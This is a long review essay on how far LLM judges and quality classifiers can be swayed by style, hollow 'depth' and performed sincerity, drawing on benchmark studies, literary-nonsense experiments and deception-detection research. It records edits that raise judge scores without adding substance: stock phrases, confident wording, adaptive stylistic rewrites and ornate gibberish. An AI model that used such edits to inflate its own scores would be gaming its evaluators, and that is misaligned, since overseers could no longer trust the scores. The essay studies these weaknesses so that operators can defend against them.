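In an earlier paper, *Style Outweighs Substance* (2024), Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues made a much stronger claim. They studied Arena-Hard-Auto, a benchmark in which an LLM judge compares a chatbot's answers to 500 questions with those of a baseline model. The chatbot's score is its win rate. They took the answers of the top-scoring chatbot in their study, altered them all in the same way, and had GPT-4o mini judge them again.

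Making the answers bland reduced the score by 8%, making them as concise as possible reduced it by 63%, and making them sarcastic reduced it by 96%. But introducing one important factual error into every answer reduced the score by only 13%.

These figures need careful interpretation because the sarcastic answers were deliberately obnoxious, and most people would reject them too. A win rate can also fall sharply after a modest change in quality if many of the comparisons were already close. The judge's leniency towards errors is more troubling. The judge may have detected the errors but given them little weight, or it may have lacked the knowledge to detect them. A more knowledgeable judge would help only in the second case.

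Feuer and colleagues also asked judges for separate verdicts on style, completeness, correctness, safety and conciseness. Across the chatbots they compared, the style score correlated with the overall score at 0.999, compared with 0.88 for correctness and 0.11 for conciseness. This does not establish that style caused the overall verdict, because a judge's overall preference for an answer might have raised its style score.

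A newer and much larger analysis by Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026), *JudgeProfile*, suggests the opposite. They gave 21 LLM judges 50,013 pairs of answers and asked each judge which answer was better overall and, in separate queries, which had more of each of 87 attributes, such as clarity, correctness or depth. The judges saw every pair in both orders, and an attribute verdict counted only if it was the same both times.

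Cao and colleagues then looked for the weights that best predicted each judge's overall choices from its own attribute verdicts. In their model, the probability that a judge prefers answer A is

$$\Pr(A) = \sigma(b + w_1 d_1 + w_2 d_2 + \dots + w_{87} d_{87})$$

Here $d_k$ is 1 if A has more of attribute $k$, −1 if the other answer has more, and 0 if the judge gave no stable verdict. The weight $w_k$ measures how much the attribute counts, $b$ is a constant, and the function $\sigma$ turns the total into a probability. To compare judges, Cao and colleagues divided the size of each weight by that judge's average, so an attribute of average importance scores 1. The last column below shows how often two judges agreed about the attribute when they preferred different answers overall.

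| Attribute | Importance | Agreement between judges who chose different winners |
|---|---|---|
| Harmfulness (counts against an answer) | 5.37 | 91.5% |
| Correctness of the final answer | 3.94 | 66.0% |
| Quality of the strategy | 2.96 | 68.4% |
| Following instructions | 2.28 | 74.6% |
| Insightfulness | 1.36 | 84.0% |
| Confidence | 0.83 | 84.4% |
| Verbosity | 0.80 | 92.5% |
| Formatting | 0.41 | 84.5% |
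| Depth | 0.27 | 89.6% |

Correctness counts for about five times as much as verbosity, and depth ranks last of the 87 attributes. Better judges may partly explain the difference from the earlier result, but the methods also differ. Feuer and colleagues compared average scores for whole chatbots, and a chatbot that is better in one way is often better in others. Cao and colleagues compared individual answers and estimated all the weights together.

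The small weight on depth doesn't show that judges are indifferent to it. The list also includes explanatory depth, detail, completeness, insightfulness and informativeness, and an answer with more of one usually has more of the others. When attributes overlap like this, the model can assign most of the weight to one of them and little to the rest. Picking whichever answer a judge called deeper matched the datasets' own labels, many of which record human preferences, 64.7% of the time. So preferred answers do tend to be deeper, but depth adds little once the other attributes are in the model. Cao and colleagues also didn't hold the content fixed, so their weights describe what goes with a judge's choice and don't measure the effect of changing the style.

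The weights also vary. Gemma-3-27B, for instance, weighted empathy more heavily than correctness, which an operator using it as a general-purpose judge might not expect.

These weights apply when a judge decides which answer is better overall. A quality classifier with a rubric that includes a depth score uses the judge's perception of depth directly, even if depth would have carried little weight in an overall verdict. Judges agree with one another about which answer is deeper, but they could all be responding to the same impressive tone.

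### A scoring system that mostly ignored style

The best evidence that an LLM-based system can resist being swayed by style comes from educational testing. In *Measuring What Matters—or What's Convenient?*, Walsh and Ivan (2026) studied a test of personal and professional skills, such as teamwork and problem-solving. Students read or watch a scenario and say what they would do. In one scenario, two friends leading a group project disagree about how strictly to schedule the work, and students explain how the friends could have planned it better with the group. The quality of the writing isn't supposed to affect the score.

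The scoring system first uses an LLM to look for features that matter to the question, such as whether the student suggests a way to resolve the conflict. A regression then turns these features into a score from 1 to 5, using weights fitted to human ratings. Walsh and Ivan chose 545 answers by 318 students, covering the full range of scores, and added different kinds of padding to them.

They report the effects as Cohen's $d$, which expresses a difference between two averages as a multiple of the standard deviation, the usual measure of how widely scores are spread:

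$$d = \frac{\text{mean after} - \text{mean before}}{\text{standard deviation}}$$

For example, one edit raised the average score from 3.11 to 3.28. The standard deviation was about 1.1, so this 0.17-point increase gives a $d$ of roughly 0.16. By a common rule of thumb, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

| Text added to the answer | Average words | Average score | Cohen's $d$ |
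|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54 | 3.11 | |
| A second copy of the answer | 107 | 2.82 | −0.24 |
| A statement of which skill the question tests | 62 | 3.09 | −0.01 |
| A summary of the scenario | 96 | 3.12 | 0.01 |
| A stock phrase about being respectful | 66 | 3.28 | 0.16 |

Repeating the answer lowered scores. Summarising the scenario made answers 77% longer but had no effect on scores, so the system does not seem to reward length. In an older system without this two-stage design, repeating the answer raised scores by an average of 0.93 on a six-point scale, according to a study by Ravindran and Choi that Walsh and Ivan cite.

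Sophisticated language raised scores only slightly as well. Walsh and Ivan had GPT-5 mini rewrite the answers at different reading levels, measured by word and sentence length. The originals were at about a US tenth-grade level. Rewriting them at a fourth- to fifth-grade level lowered the average score by only 0.11 points ($d$ = −0.09). The gap was larger between the extremes, which averaged 2.89 at third-grade level and 3.22 at thirteenth-grade level, but the simplest versions were also about a fifth shorter than the originals and may have lost some content. One answer rewritten in short, childlike sentences got 4.6, the same score as the original.

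The system even coped with random changes to as many as 30% of the characters, which left the text barely legible to a person.

A system can look robust to style because it hardly distinguishes between answers at all, as OpenReviewer did. The system Walsh and Ivan tested does distinguish between them. When they paired answers with questions about a different skill, the average score fell from 3.11 to 1.69. When they used a different question that tested the same skill, it fell to 2.38. The penalty is substantial, but an answer showing the right general behaviours can still earn some credit without addressing the question.

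The stock phrase is the edit most like stylistic mimicry, and it is the only kind of padding that raised scores. Any student could memorise the phrase, "I would approach the situation in a respectful, non-confrontational, and non-judgmental manner." The average gain was small, but the spread of scores narrowed as the average rose, which suggests that weak answers gained more than strong ones. Walsh and Ivan tried only one such phrase and recommend studying others, alone and in combination.

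Both of them work for Acuity Insights, which administers the test, and they developed the scoring system. They disclose this, and they reported the edit that worked. But they chose which edits to try, and the results cover one system on one test. An outside team free to try any edits might find more weaknesses.

### Why the results differ

At the other extreme, *Turning Bias into Bugs* (Yang, Hooi and colleagues, 2026) found that stylistic editing that adapts to the judge raised scores by 1 to 2 points on a nine-point scale.

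| Experiment | Change to the text | Change in average score | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walsh and Ivan | Answer repeated | −0.29 | 1 to 5 |
| Walsh and Ivan | Stock phrase added | +0.17 | 1 to 5 |
| Li and colleagues | One kind of rhetoric strengthened | +0.16 | up to 10 |
| Macharla Vasu and colleagues | Confident instead of hedged wording | +0.1 to +0.8, depending on the judge | 1 to 10 |
| Yang and colleagues | Adaptive stylistic edits | +1 to +2 | nine points |

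One likely reason for the gap is how the writer chooses edits. In most of these experiments, researchers chose an edit in advance and averaged its effect over every text, including those whose scores it lowered. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an edit raises the scores of a third of texts by one point, lowers another third by one point and leaves the rest unchanged. Its average effect in the table would be zero, but a writer who can see the scores will keep the edit only where it helps, and will gain a third of a point on average across all the texts.

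The size of the edit also matters, since adding one sentence leaves most of an answer's style unchanged. *AI is Misled by GenAI*, a study of automated creativity scoring, tested a fuller restyling. The scoring tools rated LLM-written answers as far more original than human ones (median $d$ = 1.46). After the researchers restyled the LLM's answers to sound human, the advantage fell to 0.80. Style seems to account for nearly half of the original gap, although the restyling may also have removed some of the ideas.

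The kind of judgement the LLM has to make may also matter. A holistic grade, such as an overall or feasibility rating, leaves the judge to work out what counts, and tone can influence that decision in many ways. Looking for named behaviours is a narrower task. If an answer already proposes a meeting to settle the schedule, repeating the proposal does not add another behaviour. This could explain why Walsh and Ivan's system held up so well, and it makes the method a possible defence. But the explanation remains untested because none of these experiments graded the same texts both ways, and the systems also differed in models, training and text length.

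The most important difference is probably whether the edit adds meaning. Repetition and longer words add none, and they raised scores from recent systems little or not at all. The stock phrase conveys something about how the student would behave, and assertive claims of novelty and firm conclusions convey something about how good the research is. So the edits that worked best were, to some extent, claims to have the target quality.

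A judge may be right to respond to such claims, because authors who sound sure of a result often have better reasons than those who don't, and a student who promises to be respectful may be more likely to be. In the experiments, however, the confidence came from an LLM that had no new evidence, and the promise came from the researchers. As with the job applications, the judge may have read the text correctly even though the text was no longer good evidence.

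How much a given shift matters also depends on the pass mark. In the earlier forum example, 200 of 1,000 posts are good and the classifier passes 180 of them. If the scores of the other 800 follow a bell curve and the pass mark is one standard deviation above their average, about 16% of them pass, or 127 posts, and 59% of all the posts that pass are good. If all 800 scores then rose by the stock phrase's average effect ($d$ = 0.16), 160 of those posts would pass, and the share of good posts among those passed would fall to 53%. If the scores rose by a whole standard deviation, 400 would pass and the share would fall to 31%.

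## Do LLM judges mistake the sound of depth for depth?

LLM judges sometimes mistake writing that sounds deep for writing that is deep. Several OpenAI models have given nearly meaningless passages high marks for literary quality, and in one experiment an open model from Meta gave every AI-written story a perfect score for creativity. But recent judges give little credit for difficult words alone, and even in 2023 GPT-4 rated empty sentences below sentences that people found profound.

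An LLM judge can give hollow text a high score because of two faults. Some judges score everything too high, which an operator can largely correct by raising the pass mark. Others rank hollow text above text with more substance, which changing the pass mark can't correct.

### Sentences that mean nothing

Psychologists already had a test for false depth. In 2015, Pennycook and colleagues asked 198 people to rate "pseudo-profound" statements from 1 (not at all profound) to 5 (very profound). These statements are grammatical and sound weighty but have no meaning, such as "Consciousness is the growth of coherence, and of us." The study also included mundane and motivational statements.

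*Large Language Models are biased to overestimate profoundness* (Herrera-Berg, Vergara Browne et al., 2023) tested GPT-4 and five smaller models on these statements. People had rated the pseudo-profound ones 2.56 on average, below the middle of the scale. GPT-4 rated them 3.70, closer to "definitely profound" than to "fairly profound".

GPT-4 still ranked the three types as people did, with mundane statements lowest, motivational ones highest and the nonsense in between. Its main error was to overrate all three types by roughly the same amount, so raising the pass mark by about 1.1 points would have brought its judgments of the nonsense much closer to people's. A higher pass mark would not have worked as well for most of the smaller models, because Flan-T5 and Vicuna overrated only the nonsense, and two versions of Llama 2 overrated it more than the other statements. The exception, Tk-Instruct,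 gave low ratings to everything, including the motivational statements.

Telling GPT-4 to reason step by step made no significant difference. This is weak evidence about today's reasoning models, because Herrera-Berg and colleagues had each model answer with a single token, so it couldn't write out its reasoning. But showing GPT-4 one or three worked examples lowered its ratings of the nonsense to about the human level and hardly changed its ratings of the other statements.

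It is unclear why the models gave such high ratings. One possible cause is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which developers train a model to produce answers that people prefer. The version of Llama 2 with this training rated every type of statement higher than the version without it. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) found that RLHF also made a later model, Llama-3-8B, write more empty rhetoric and more evasive and unsupported claims. Writing empty rhetoric differs from rating it highly, but training on the preferences of people who like impressive language could cause both.

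Another possible cause is vocabulary. A student project at the University of Newcastle, described on the website of Australia's mathematical sciences institute (AMSI, 2026), examined how LLMs internally represent 600 statements, including 200 profound quotations. The student concluded that the models were picking up abstract words rather than depth. If so, the problem may be worse for classifiers like the FineWeb-Edu filter, which work directly from such representations.

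### A street scene, overwritten

Pseudo-profound statements are only a sentence long, but Christoph Heilig, a researcher at Ludwig Maximilian University in Munich, tested much newer models on short passages. *ChatGPT's taste for literary nonsense sparks alarm*, an AFP report in The Star from March 2026, describes the experiment. Heilig began with three plain sentences about a man who walks down a street in the rain and sees a surveillance camera. He then wrote increasingly far-fetched versions, adding references to the body, film-noir atmosphere and technical jargon, and asked the models to rate each version's literary quality out of 10.

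The most extreme versions were close to gibberish. One began "Goetterdaemmerung's corpus haemorrhaged through cryptographic hash" and went on to describe photons whispering prayers. OpenAI's models, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, consistently rated such nonsense higher, even with reasoning on.

This looks like misranking, because the ratings stayed high after the text had stopped making sense. A judge could reasonably prefer a version with some atmosphere to the plain one, whose three flat sentences have little literary quality. AFP gives no average scores, so it is hard to say how large the effect was, and all the models in its report are OpenAI's.

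Heilig also added nonsense to arguments and asked the models to evaluate them. The additions made some evaluations better and others worse. A judge has some reason to mark an argument down for containing nonsense, but no reason to mark it up.

Heilig had published a similar experiment in August 2025. Afterwards he noticed GPT describing some of his test phrases as a "literary experiment", and he suspects that someone at OpenAI had modified the model to recognise them. More innocently, the phrases may have entered the training data once they were online, or GPT may have described them that way without having seen them before, since the description is fair. Whatever the reason, a judge that handles published examples well may still fail on new ones, so an operator should test it on unpublished nonsense.

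### Are people any different?

Henry Shevlin, a philosopher of AI at Cambridge who was not involved in the research, told AFP that it wasn't clear to him that human beings are so very different. The evidence partly supports him. People also rated pseudo-profound statements above mundane ones, though some people are more easily impressed than others. Erceg, Greenberg and Cobeta (2024), in *Do people with higher IQ rate pseudo-profound made-up statements as less profound*, tested 672 people and found a correlation of −0.28 between IQ and how profound they rated such statements. IQ therefore accounted for only about 8% of the variation in ratings, so many people with high IQs must have been impressed too.

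People can also enjoy a text while noticing that something is wrong with it. *LLMs Generate Kitsch* (2026) took ten stories that had done well in a flash-fiction competition and had GPT-4o write a new story from the premise of each. Readers who didn't know which was which found the AI stories more kitschy, even when they liked them better. This suggests that asking only how good a text is can miss a weakness that a more specific question would reveal. However, the study didn't ask an LLM judge how kitschy the stories were.

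Even if an LLM judge is no easier to fool than an average reader, it may do more harm because it has the same blind spots for every submission, whereas five editors at a magazine would each have different ones. Shevlin warned that the effect leaves automated processes "ripe for exploitation" when people barely supervise them, and gave the example of journals that use LLMs to review papers.

### Recognising nonsense in a question

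Peter Gostev's BullshitBench tests other companies' models on a related skill, noticing that a question makes no sense. Its questions are built on plausible-sounding technical nonsense. According to Arena, a platform for comparing AI models, Gostev has tested more than 80 models from 16 providers. Three LLM judges grade whether each model pushes back clearly, pushes back partly or accepts the nonsense, and they agree about 80% of the time.

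The Stack's *Claude is much better at calling bull on nonsense prompts* reports that models from every provider accepted nonsense prompts at least half the time until the second half of 2025. Anthropic's Claude models then began to push back more than 70% of the time. Other providers' progress has been uneven. *BullshitBench v2*, Gostev's own page for the benchmark, recorded in May 2026 that the chat version of GPT-5.5 pushed back clearly on 34 of 100 questions and partly on another 39.

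So not all LLMs fail this way, and Heilig's results for OpenAI's models may not hold for Claude. But a model that would object to a senseless question might still score a senseless passage, because a request to rate a text's literary quality out of 10 presupposes that it has some.

More reasoning does not reliably help in either task. *AbstentionBench* tested 20 leading models on questions they should decline to answer, such as those with false premises, and found that training models to reason made them 24% worse at declining on average. A carefully written system prompt (the operator's standing instructions to the model) helped.

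If an operator instead told the judge to be suspicious of anything that reads like nonsense, the judge would probably also reject strange writing that does mean something, including work by some of the more original writers. *Drivel-ology* (2025) tested models on text in several languages that looks absurd but has layers of meaning, often dependent on a particular culture. The models largely missed those layers, although larger models did better.

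### Stories with perfect scores

Most text that people submit to a magazine or forum makes sense, so a more realistic test is whether judges can tell competent writing from writing that also has depth. *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi, 2026) compared 100 stories by members of a Reddit writing forum with 100 stories by five LLMs, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. A group of 115 people rated the stories from 1 to 5 on creativity and ten related qualities. The LLM judge, Meta's open model Llama 3.3 70B, rated them on the same qualities, one at a time. Neither the people nor the model was told who had written each story.

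| Quality | People: human stories | People: AI stories | LLM judge: human stories | LLM judge: AI stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creativity | 3.16 | 3.27 | 4.90 | 5.00 |
| Originality | 3.13 | 3.18 | 4.68 | 5.00 |
| Surprise | 3.20 | 3.07 | 4.77 | 4.90 |
| Elaboration | 3.17 | 3.54 | 4.86 | 5.00 |
| Authenticity | 3.27 | 3.50 | 4.42 | 4.97 |

People rated the two sets similarly, with statistically significant differences only for elaboration and authenticity, both in favour of the AI stories. The LLM judge scored the AI stories higher on all eleven qualities, and on six of them it gave every AI story a 5.

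Some of this is leniency, which the instructions may have encouraged. Under them, a 5 meant "clear, strong, unambiguous evidence" of a quality, whereas on the readers' scale it meant "excellent". A competent story can show clear evidence of creativity without being excellent. But the judge used the same instructions for both sets, so they don't explain why it scored one higher. Raising the pass mark wouldn't help either, because it can't separate a hundred stories that all have the maximum score.

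Llama's preference may have been for a style that LLMs share. Tutone and colleagues call it a self-preference bias, but Llama wrote none of the stories.

For the human stories, where the judge's scores did vary, they measured agreement with Kendall's $\tau$, which compares how two sets of scores rank the same items. Leaving ties aside, it is

$$\tau = \frac{\text{pairs in the same order} - \text{pairs in the opposite order}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

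The best result was 0.31, for elaboration. If there were no ties, the judge and the readers would have put about 66 of every 100 pairs of stories in the same order, compared with 50 by chance. The result was 0.23 for creativity and only 0.01 for surprise.

The judge also seems to have used abundant detail as a proxy for creativity. Its creativity scores followed its elaboration scores most closely and had no relation to its surprise scores, whereas the stories that people called creative tended to be those they also found novel, original and surprising.

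The experiment has weaknesses that probably exaggerate the gap between the judge and the readers. Each story had only about two human ratings, so the readers' averages are too noisy for even a perfect judge to match closely. More than 90% of the readers were native Italian speakers, and Gemini 3 Pro translated the human stories into Italian. Anyone who read those translations was comparing AI stories with human plots told in AI prose, which may be why the two sets seemed so similar. The experiment also used only one judge, Llama 3.3.

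*Evaluating the Creativity of LLMs in Persian Literary Text Generation* (2025) found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet's creativity ratings closely matched those of human annotators, while GPT-4o's matched less well and tended to favour machine-written texts. *Literary Language Mashup* (2026) compared LLMs with human judges of very short fiction and concluded that the models could offer a first opinion but not replace human judges.

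### When depth means moving a reader

An older experiment had more encouraging results, partly because it defined depth differently. *Measuring Psychological Depth in Language Models* (Harel-Canada, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 95 works on literature and psychology and reduced 143 criteria to five. Its Psychological Depth Scale scores a story from 1 to 5 for authenticity, empathy, engagement, narrative complexity and how strongly it provokes emotion.

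Five students of English or psychology rated 97 stories after a training session. They agreed well, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.72, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance-level agreement. GPT-4o's ratings had an average correlation of 0.51 with theirs when it was prompted with several personas. Llama-3-70B reached 0.68 for empathy and 0.62 for narrative complexity.

These figures are better than those of Tutone and colleagues, but the task was easier. The stories came from models ranging from the smallest Llama 2 to GPT-4, and from Reddit users with a handful of votes to more than a thousand. Judges can distinguish good from bad more easily than good from slightly better. Having five trained readers per story also gives a steadier average for comparison.

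The students rated GPT-4's stories higher than popular Reddit stories for empathy and narrative complexity, and their ratings on the other three criteria did not differ significantly. Four of the five criteria concern how a story is built or how it affects readers. A story that moves its readers does so whoever wrote it, so it would be wrong to call this false depth. The fifth criterion, authenticity, depends on whether a story expresses genuine human experience. Readers can't check that from the text, and they took 73% of GPT-4's stories for human work. This problem is far more serious when a post claims to describe the writer's own life.

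In research described in 404 Media's *AI Fiction Is Easy to Detect Because It's Stupid and Bad*, the narrator explained the theme outright in 77% of AI stories and 52% of human ones. Characters in AI stories also used dialogue for philosophical debate more often (59% compared with 34%). Explaining a theme outright resembles the stronger claims of merit that raised the scientific papers' scores. Whether LLM judges reward a stated theme in fiction is untested, but a judge looking for evidence of depth will find it more easily when the narrator states the theme.

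### Famous prose, taken apart

If LLM judges simply rewarded fancy words, removing them should sharply lower a passage's score. Moëll (2026), in *What is Good?*, tested this with passages by Toni Morrison, Gabriel García Márquez, Virginia Woolf, F. Scott Fitzgerald and George Orwell, weakening each by hand in several ways. For instance, the "spiteful" house in the opening of Morrison's *Beloved* became "mean". The reasoning model DeepSeek R1 scored every version out of 10 in five separate runs, and a second model, QwQ, scored each version once.

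| Change to the passage | Points lost, DeepSeek R1 | Points lost, QwQ |
|---|---|---|
| Simpler vocabulary | 0.41 | 0.40 |
| Imagery removed | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| Uniform short sentences | 1.99 | 1.20 |
| Author's voice made generic | 2.34 | 4.50 |
| Sentence structure simplified | 2.78 | 3.20 |
| All of these | 5.64 | 3.80 |

Vocabulary mattered least. DeepSeek R1's written reasoning often praised precise word choice in good prose, but its scores hardly depended on vocabulary, so operators should not rely on a judge's explanation to learn what raises its scores. In a separate part of the study, news articles had the most complex language of any category by standard readability formulas, but DeepSeek R1 scored them well below literary prose.

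These results count against the idea that judges confuse big words with good writing, but they don't show that judges respond to meaning. "Structure" here means how sentences fit together, which is also a matter of style. Responding to structure is fine for a literary judge, because it is part of what makes these passages good. It would be a fault in a judge of ideas, because putting an insight in short sentences doesn't make it less true.

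Moëll also wrote passages on new subjects in the styles of five famous authors. They averaged 7.8, compared with 9.3 for the originals. The Morrison imitation scored 9.0 and the Kazuo Ishiguro imitation 5.8, so imitating a great writer did not guarantee a high score. It is unclear how much of the gap between imitations and originals reflects quality. Moëll accepts that the originals are better, but DeepSeek R1 recognised four of the five literary texts in the main benchmark, and their reputation may have raised their scores. Recognition may also have limited the drop in scores when only the vocabulary changed. No human readers rated the passages.

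This need not contradict Heilig's experiment, in which exotic vocabulary seemed to help a great deal. The two experiments used different models and changed the text in opposite directions. Replacing "spiteful" with "mean" leaves a good sentence almost intact, but rewriting a street scene with whispering photons also changes its imagery, rhythm and voice. As with hedging in scientific papers, adding a feature and removing it need not have equal and opposite effects.

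### Which false depth gets through

LLM judges catch false depth best when it consists mainly of vocabulary. Long words no longer save a dull passage from a low score, as they did with e-rater. Operators can also handle isolated meaningless sentences by raising the pass mark or adding worked examples, provided the judge ranks such sentences roughly as people do. Gibberish in a literary style can still pass, at least with the OpenAI models that Heilig tested, but a person who looked at the featured texts would spot it at once.

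Fluent text that makes sense and has little to say is harder to catch. Suppose that two members of the burnout forum write about their recovery:

> Burnout taught me that rest is not the opposite of work. It is the soil that work grows in.

> I stopped answering email after six. It took three weeks before I slept through the night.

Both posts are invented. The first has a general lesson, a metaphor and a balanced rhythm, and anyone could write it without having learned anything. The second contains something that another member could try. A judge that scores "depth" would probably prefer the first, and many people would too. A nonsense detector wouldn't help, because the sentence about soil makes sense and may be true.

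In the closest test of such a choice, Ji and colleagues compared plain, sound ideas with persuasive, weak ones, and judges differed widely. The forum's operator would therefore need to test the chosen judge on pairs of members' posts before trusting its scores for depth.

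## Can a judge tell a sincere disclosure from a performed one?

A judge that has only the text can't reliably tell a sincere disclosure from a performed one. In experiments, classifiers distinguish lies from honest statements about 74% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They do worse on unfamiliar kinds of text, and performers can copy the cues they rely on. Recent rubrics for scoring self-disclosure give intimate writing high scores whether or not it is true.

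### The same words from two authors

Depth is at least partly in the text, so a more perceptive judge can find more of it. Sincerity is not, and the argument for this has four steps:

1. A disclosure is sincere if its words match what the author has lived through, believes and feels.
2. An author for whom they match and an author for whom they don't can submit the same words.
3. A classifier that receives only the words has to treat the two submissions alike.
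4. So a score based only on the words can't establish that a disclosure is sincere.

*What if Deception Cannot be Detected?* (Velutharambath, Sassenberg and Klinger, 2025) gives the example of two people who both argue that the Earth is flat. One believes it and is sincere though wrong, while the other doesn't believe it and is being deceptive with the same argument. A statement can also be true but insincere. For example, someone who thinks that the Sun goes round the Earth might write the opposite to seem well informed.

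Checking facts can therefore expose an invented event, but it doesn't show whether the author is sincere. A forum member might describe a real breakdown only to win sympathy before asking for money, and every sentence would pass a fact check.

Step 2 holds even for long posts. Two people would never write the same 500 words by chance, but a performer can copy a sincere post from another website and change the names. Step 3 needs a small qualification because an LLM judge may give the same text different scores on different runs, though that variation doesn't depend on who wrote the text. The argument also applies to a more capable model, and to a psychologist who has only the same page to read.

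By this argument, a way of writing can't prove that a disclosure is sincere, but it can still be evidence of sincerity if performers use it less often than sincere members do. So a judge can do well only if performers leave traces they can't easily remove.

### Do liars leave traces?

Psychologists have proposed several signs of lying. Inventing a story takes mental effort, so lies may be shorter and simpler. Real memories may contain more sights, sounds and places. Liars may use "I" less often, to distance themselves from the lie, and may avoid details that someone could check.

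In *A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection*, Loconte, Festor and colleagues (2026) reviewed 25 years of attempts to build classifiers that detect lies from words. They pooled 3,653 models and estimated an average accuracy of 74.4% when half of the statements are lies. Because trained people who code statements by hand reach a similar accuracy, about 70%, Loconte and colleagues suggested a ceiling of 70–75%. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2025) reports that people without such methods are right only about 54% of the time, so the classifiers improve on intuition.

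LLMs have not improved on the best accuracy so far. In the pooled results, they were 1.2 percentage points less accurate than simple statistical models, while smaller language models that researchers had usually trained for the task were 3.5 points more accurate. Most researchers had only prompted the LLMs. The literature search also ended in March 2025, so newer models may do better.

Accuracy would probably be lower than 74% on a real forum. Only about one in eight of the reports used statements whose truth the researchers could fully verify. Testing a classifier on a different dataset lowered its accuracy by up to 4.7 points on average, and in some studies accuracy fell to chance on a new topic. A quarter of the reports used a family of hotel-review datasets in which the genuine reviews came from TripAdvisor and the fake ones from paid crowdworkers. A classifier can do well on these datasets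 by learning differences in how the two groups write rather than signs of lying.

Velutharambath and colleagues tried to remove such shortcuts. They showed each participant ten statements, such as that camels store water in their humps, and asked which one the participant believed most strongly. The participant then wrote one argument for that statement and one for its opposite, with the promise of a bonus for being convincing. This produced 1,772 texts in German and English, half of them deceptive. None of the linguistic cues they tested correlated significantly with deception. Every type of classifier performed close to chance, and larger LLMs did little better than small ones.

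The LLMs' explanations of their wrong answers show that they treated correct facts and expressions of personal opinion as signs of honesty. Relying on expressions of personal opinion is a serious weakness in a sincerity judge, because someone performing sincerity would adopt a personal tone.

Velutharambath and colleagues also tested their models on an older dataset of 1,640 true and false accounts of people's plans for the coming week. These accounts are closer to a personal forum post than an argument about camels is. Trained classifiers found some patterns in them, but prompted LLMs were not much better than chance.

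Lies may also be easier to detect when more is at stake. *Theory-Guided Deception Detection* (2026) describes research in which accuracy was only slightly above chance for hotel reviews and opinions about friends, but nearly 80% for real trials. The trial result is hard to interpret because the best-known dataset of trial testimony takes its labels partly from verdicts, so a classifier may learn what courts find convincing.

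Suppose, generously, that a forum's detector is right about 74.4% of sincere posts and 74.4% of performed ones. If 900 of 1,000 posts are sincere, the results are:

| | Passed | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Sincere posts | 670 | 230 |
| Performed posts | 26 | 74 |

The share of sincere posts among those that pass rises from 90% to 96%, which is a useful gain. But the forum has flagged a quarter of its sincere members, and three out of four flagged posts are sincere. Loconte and colleagues found a similar problem in their pooled results. When 90% of statements belonged to one class, the estimated accuracy was 83.6%, lower than the 90% they would have got by assigning every statement to that class.

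### Contradictions in longer texts

A long post gives performers more chances to contradict themselves. For example, an author might write that she has lived alone since 2019, and three paragraphs later that her husband found her on the kitchen floor in 2022. An LLM judge could notice this contradiction, and the performer can't fix it by sounding more emotional.

A contradiction shows that something in the post is wrong, but not that the author is insincere. Honest people confuse dates, especially when describing a bad period of their lives, and some change details to protect a relative's privacy. A post with no contradictions isn't necessarily sincere either, because a performer can keep the story simple or check it before posting.

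In one prompt, Velutharambath and colleagues told the models to consider contradictions, emotional consistency and plausibility. This brought no real improvement on the arguments about beliefs. But those texts were only about four sentences long, which leaves little room for a contradiction, so the method could still work on longer posts. Even there, it would probably catch only careless performers.

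### What self-disclosure rubrics measure

An operator who wants sincere posts might borrow an existing rubric for self-disclosure. *Dynamic In-Group Persona Generation for Enhancing Human-AI Rapport* (Oh, Jung and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-4o to score each turn of a conversation from 0 to 3. Surface facts such as a job title earn a 1, and concrete personal difficulties earn a 2. The top score is for "Highly personal and vulnerable information", such as mental health struggles, strong shame or being fired, with clearly expressed emotions and specific context. The prompt tells the judge to "just score based on what is written here".

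This rubric doesn't measure sincerity, because Oh and colleagues also applied it to a chatbot. They were studying whether people feel more rapport with a chatbot whose invented past includes the same career worries they have. They told the judge that "only the content matters", and it scored the chatbot's "disclosures" on the same scale as the user's. The chatbot could therefore earn a 3 for describing how it felt about losing a job, even though it has never had one.

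The chatbot's invented disclosures may also have prompted users to make real ones. After it made a personal disclosure (a score of 2 or 3), users replied with one of their own 62% of the time, compared with 25% after its other messages. The topic of conversation could explain part of this difference.

Another of their rubrics scored the invented life stories for "Narrative Authenticity", which it defines as realism, specificity and plausibility. Good fiction has all three, and every story that users chose received 4 out of 4. The average fell to 2.01 when Oh and colleagues paired the stories with other users' conversations, so the judge was responding to how well a story addressed the user's problem, not to whether anyone had lived through it.

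A newer rubric, from *Supporting Without Taking Over* (2026), has a similar gap. GPT-5.2-chat uses it to score people's gratitude writing from 1 to 3. For feelings, a text gets a 3 for "Expressions of deep feelings" and a 1 if it expresses no feelings, even if it describes what happened.

Researchers do check such scores, but they check them against human readers. Chen, Swartz and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling of Therapist-Client Dynamics in Psychotherapy Using LLM-Based Assessments*, had GPT-4o-mini grade clients' statements in therapy transcripts as general, medium or high disclosure. Three trained students graded 150 of the statements as well. The researchers measured agreement with an intraclass correlation, on which 1 is perfect:

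| Comparison | Intraclass correlation |
|---|---|
| Students with one another | 0.75 |
| GPT-4o-mini with the students | 0.78 |
| Range across six LLMs, each compared with the students | 0.78 to 0.83 |

These results are good, but they look slightly better than they are because this version of the measure describes the reliability of averaged ratings, which is usually higher than the agreement between single ratings. The ordinary correlation between the LLM's grades and the students' was 0.62.

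The students, like the LLM, had only the transcripts, so they could judge how private a statement was but not whether it was true. Chen and colleagues deliberately chose qualities that a reader can observe in the text alone. That rule is sensible for their purpose, but it excludes sincerity. The exclusion probably does little harm in their study, because the clients had no reason to invent problems to raise a score that did not yet exist. Members of a forum that promotes high-scoring posts do have a reason to invent problems.

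Asking the judge directly about sincerity doesn't solve the problem. In *An LLM's Apology*, a deliberately humorous conference paper, Stone and Soligo (2025) had LLMs invent excuses for cancelling plans and had GPT-4o grade them, partly on "How sincere did the cancellation sound?" GPT-4o often rated messages of condolence as sincere even when they still contained unfilled placeholders for the dead friend's name and the date. The paper doesn't report how often this happened. Newer judges would probably notice the placeholders, but filling them in would not make an invented excuse any more sincere.

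### Human readers share the wrong cues

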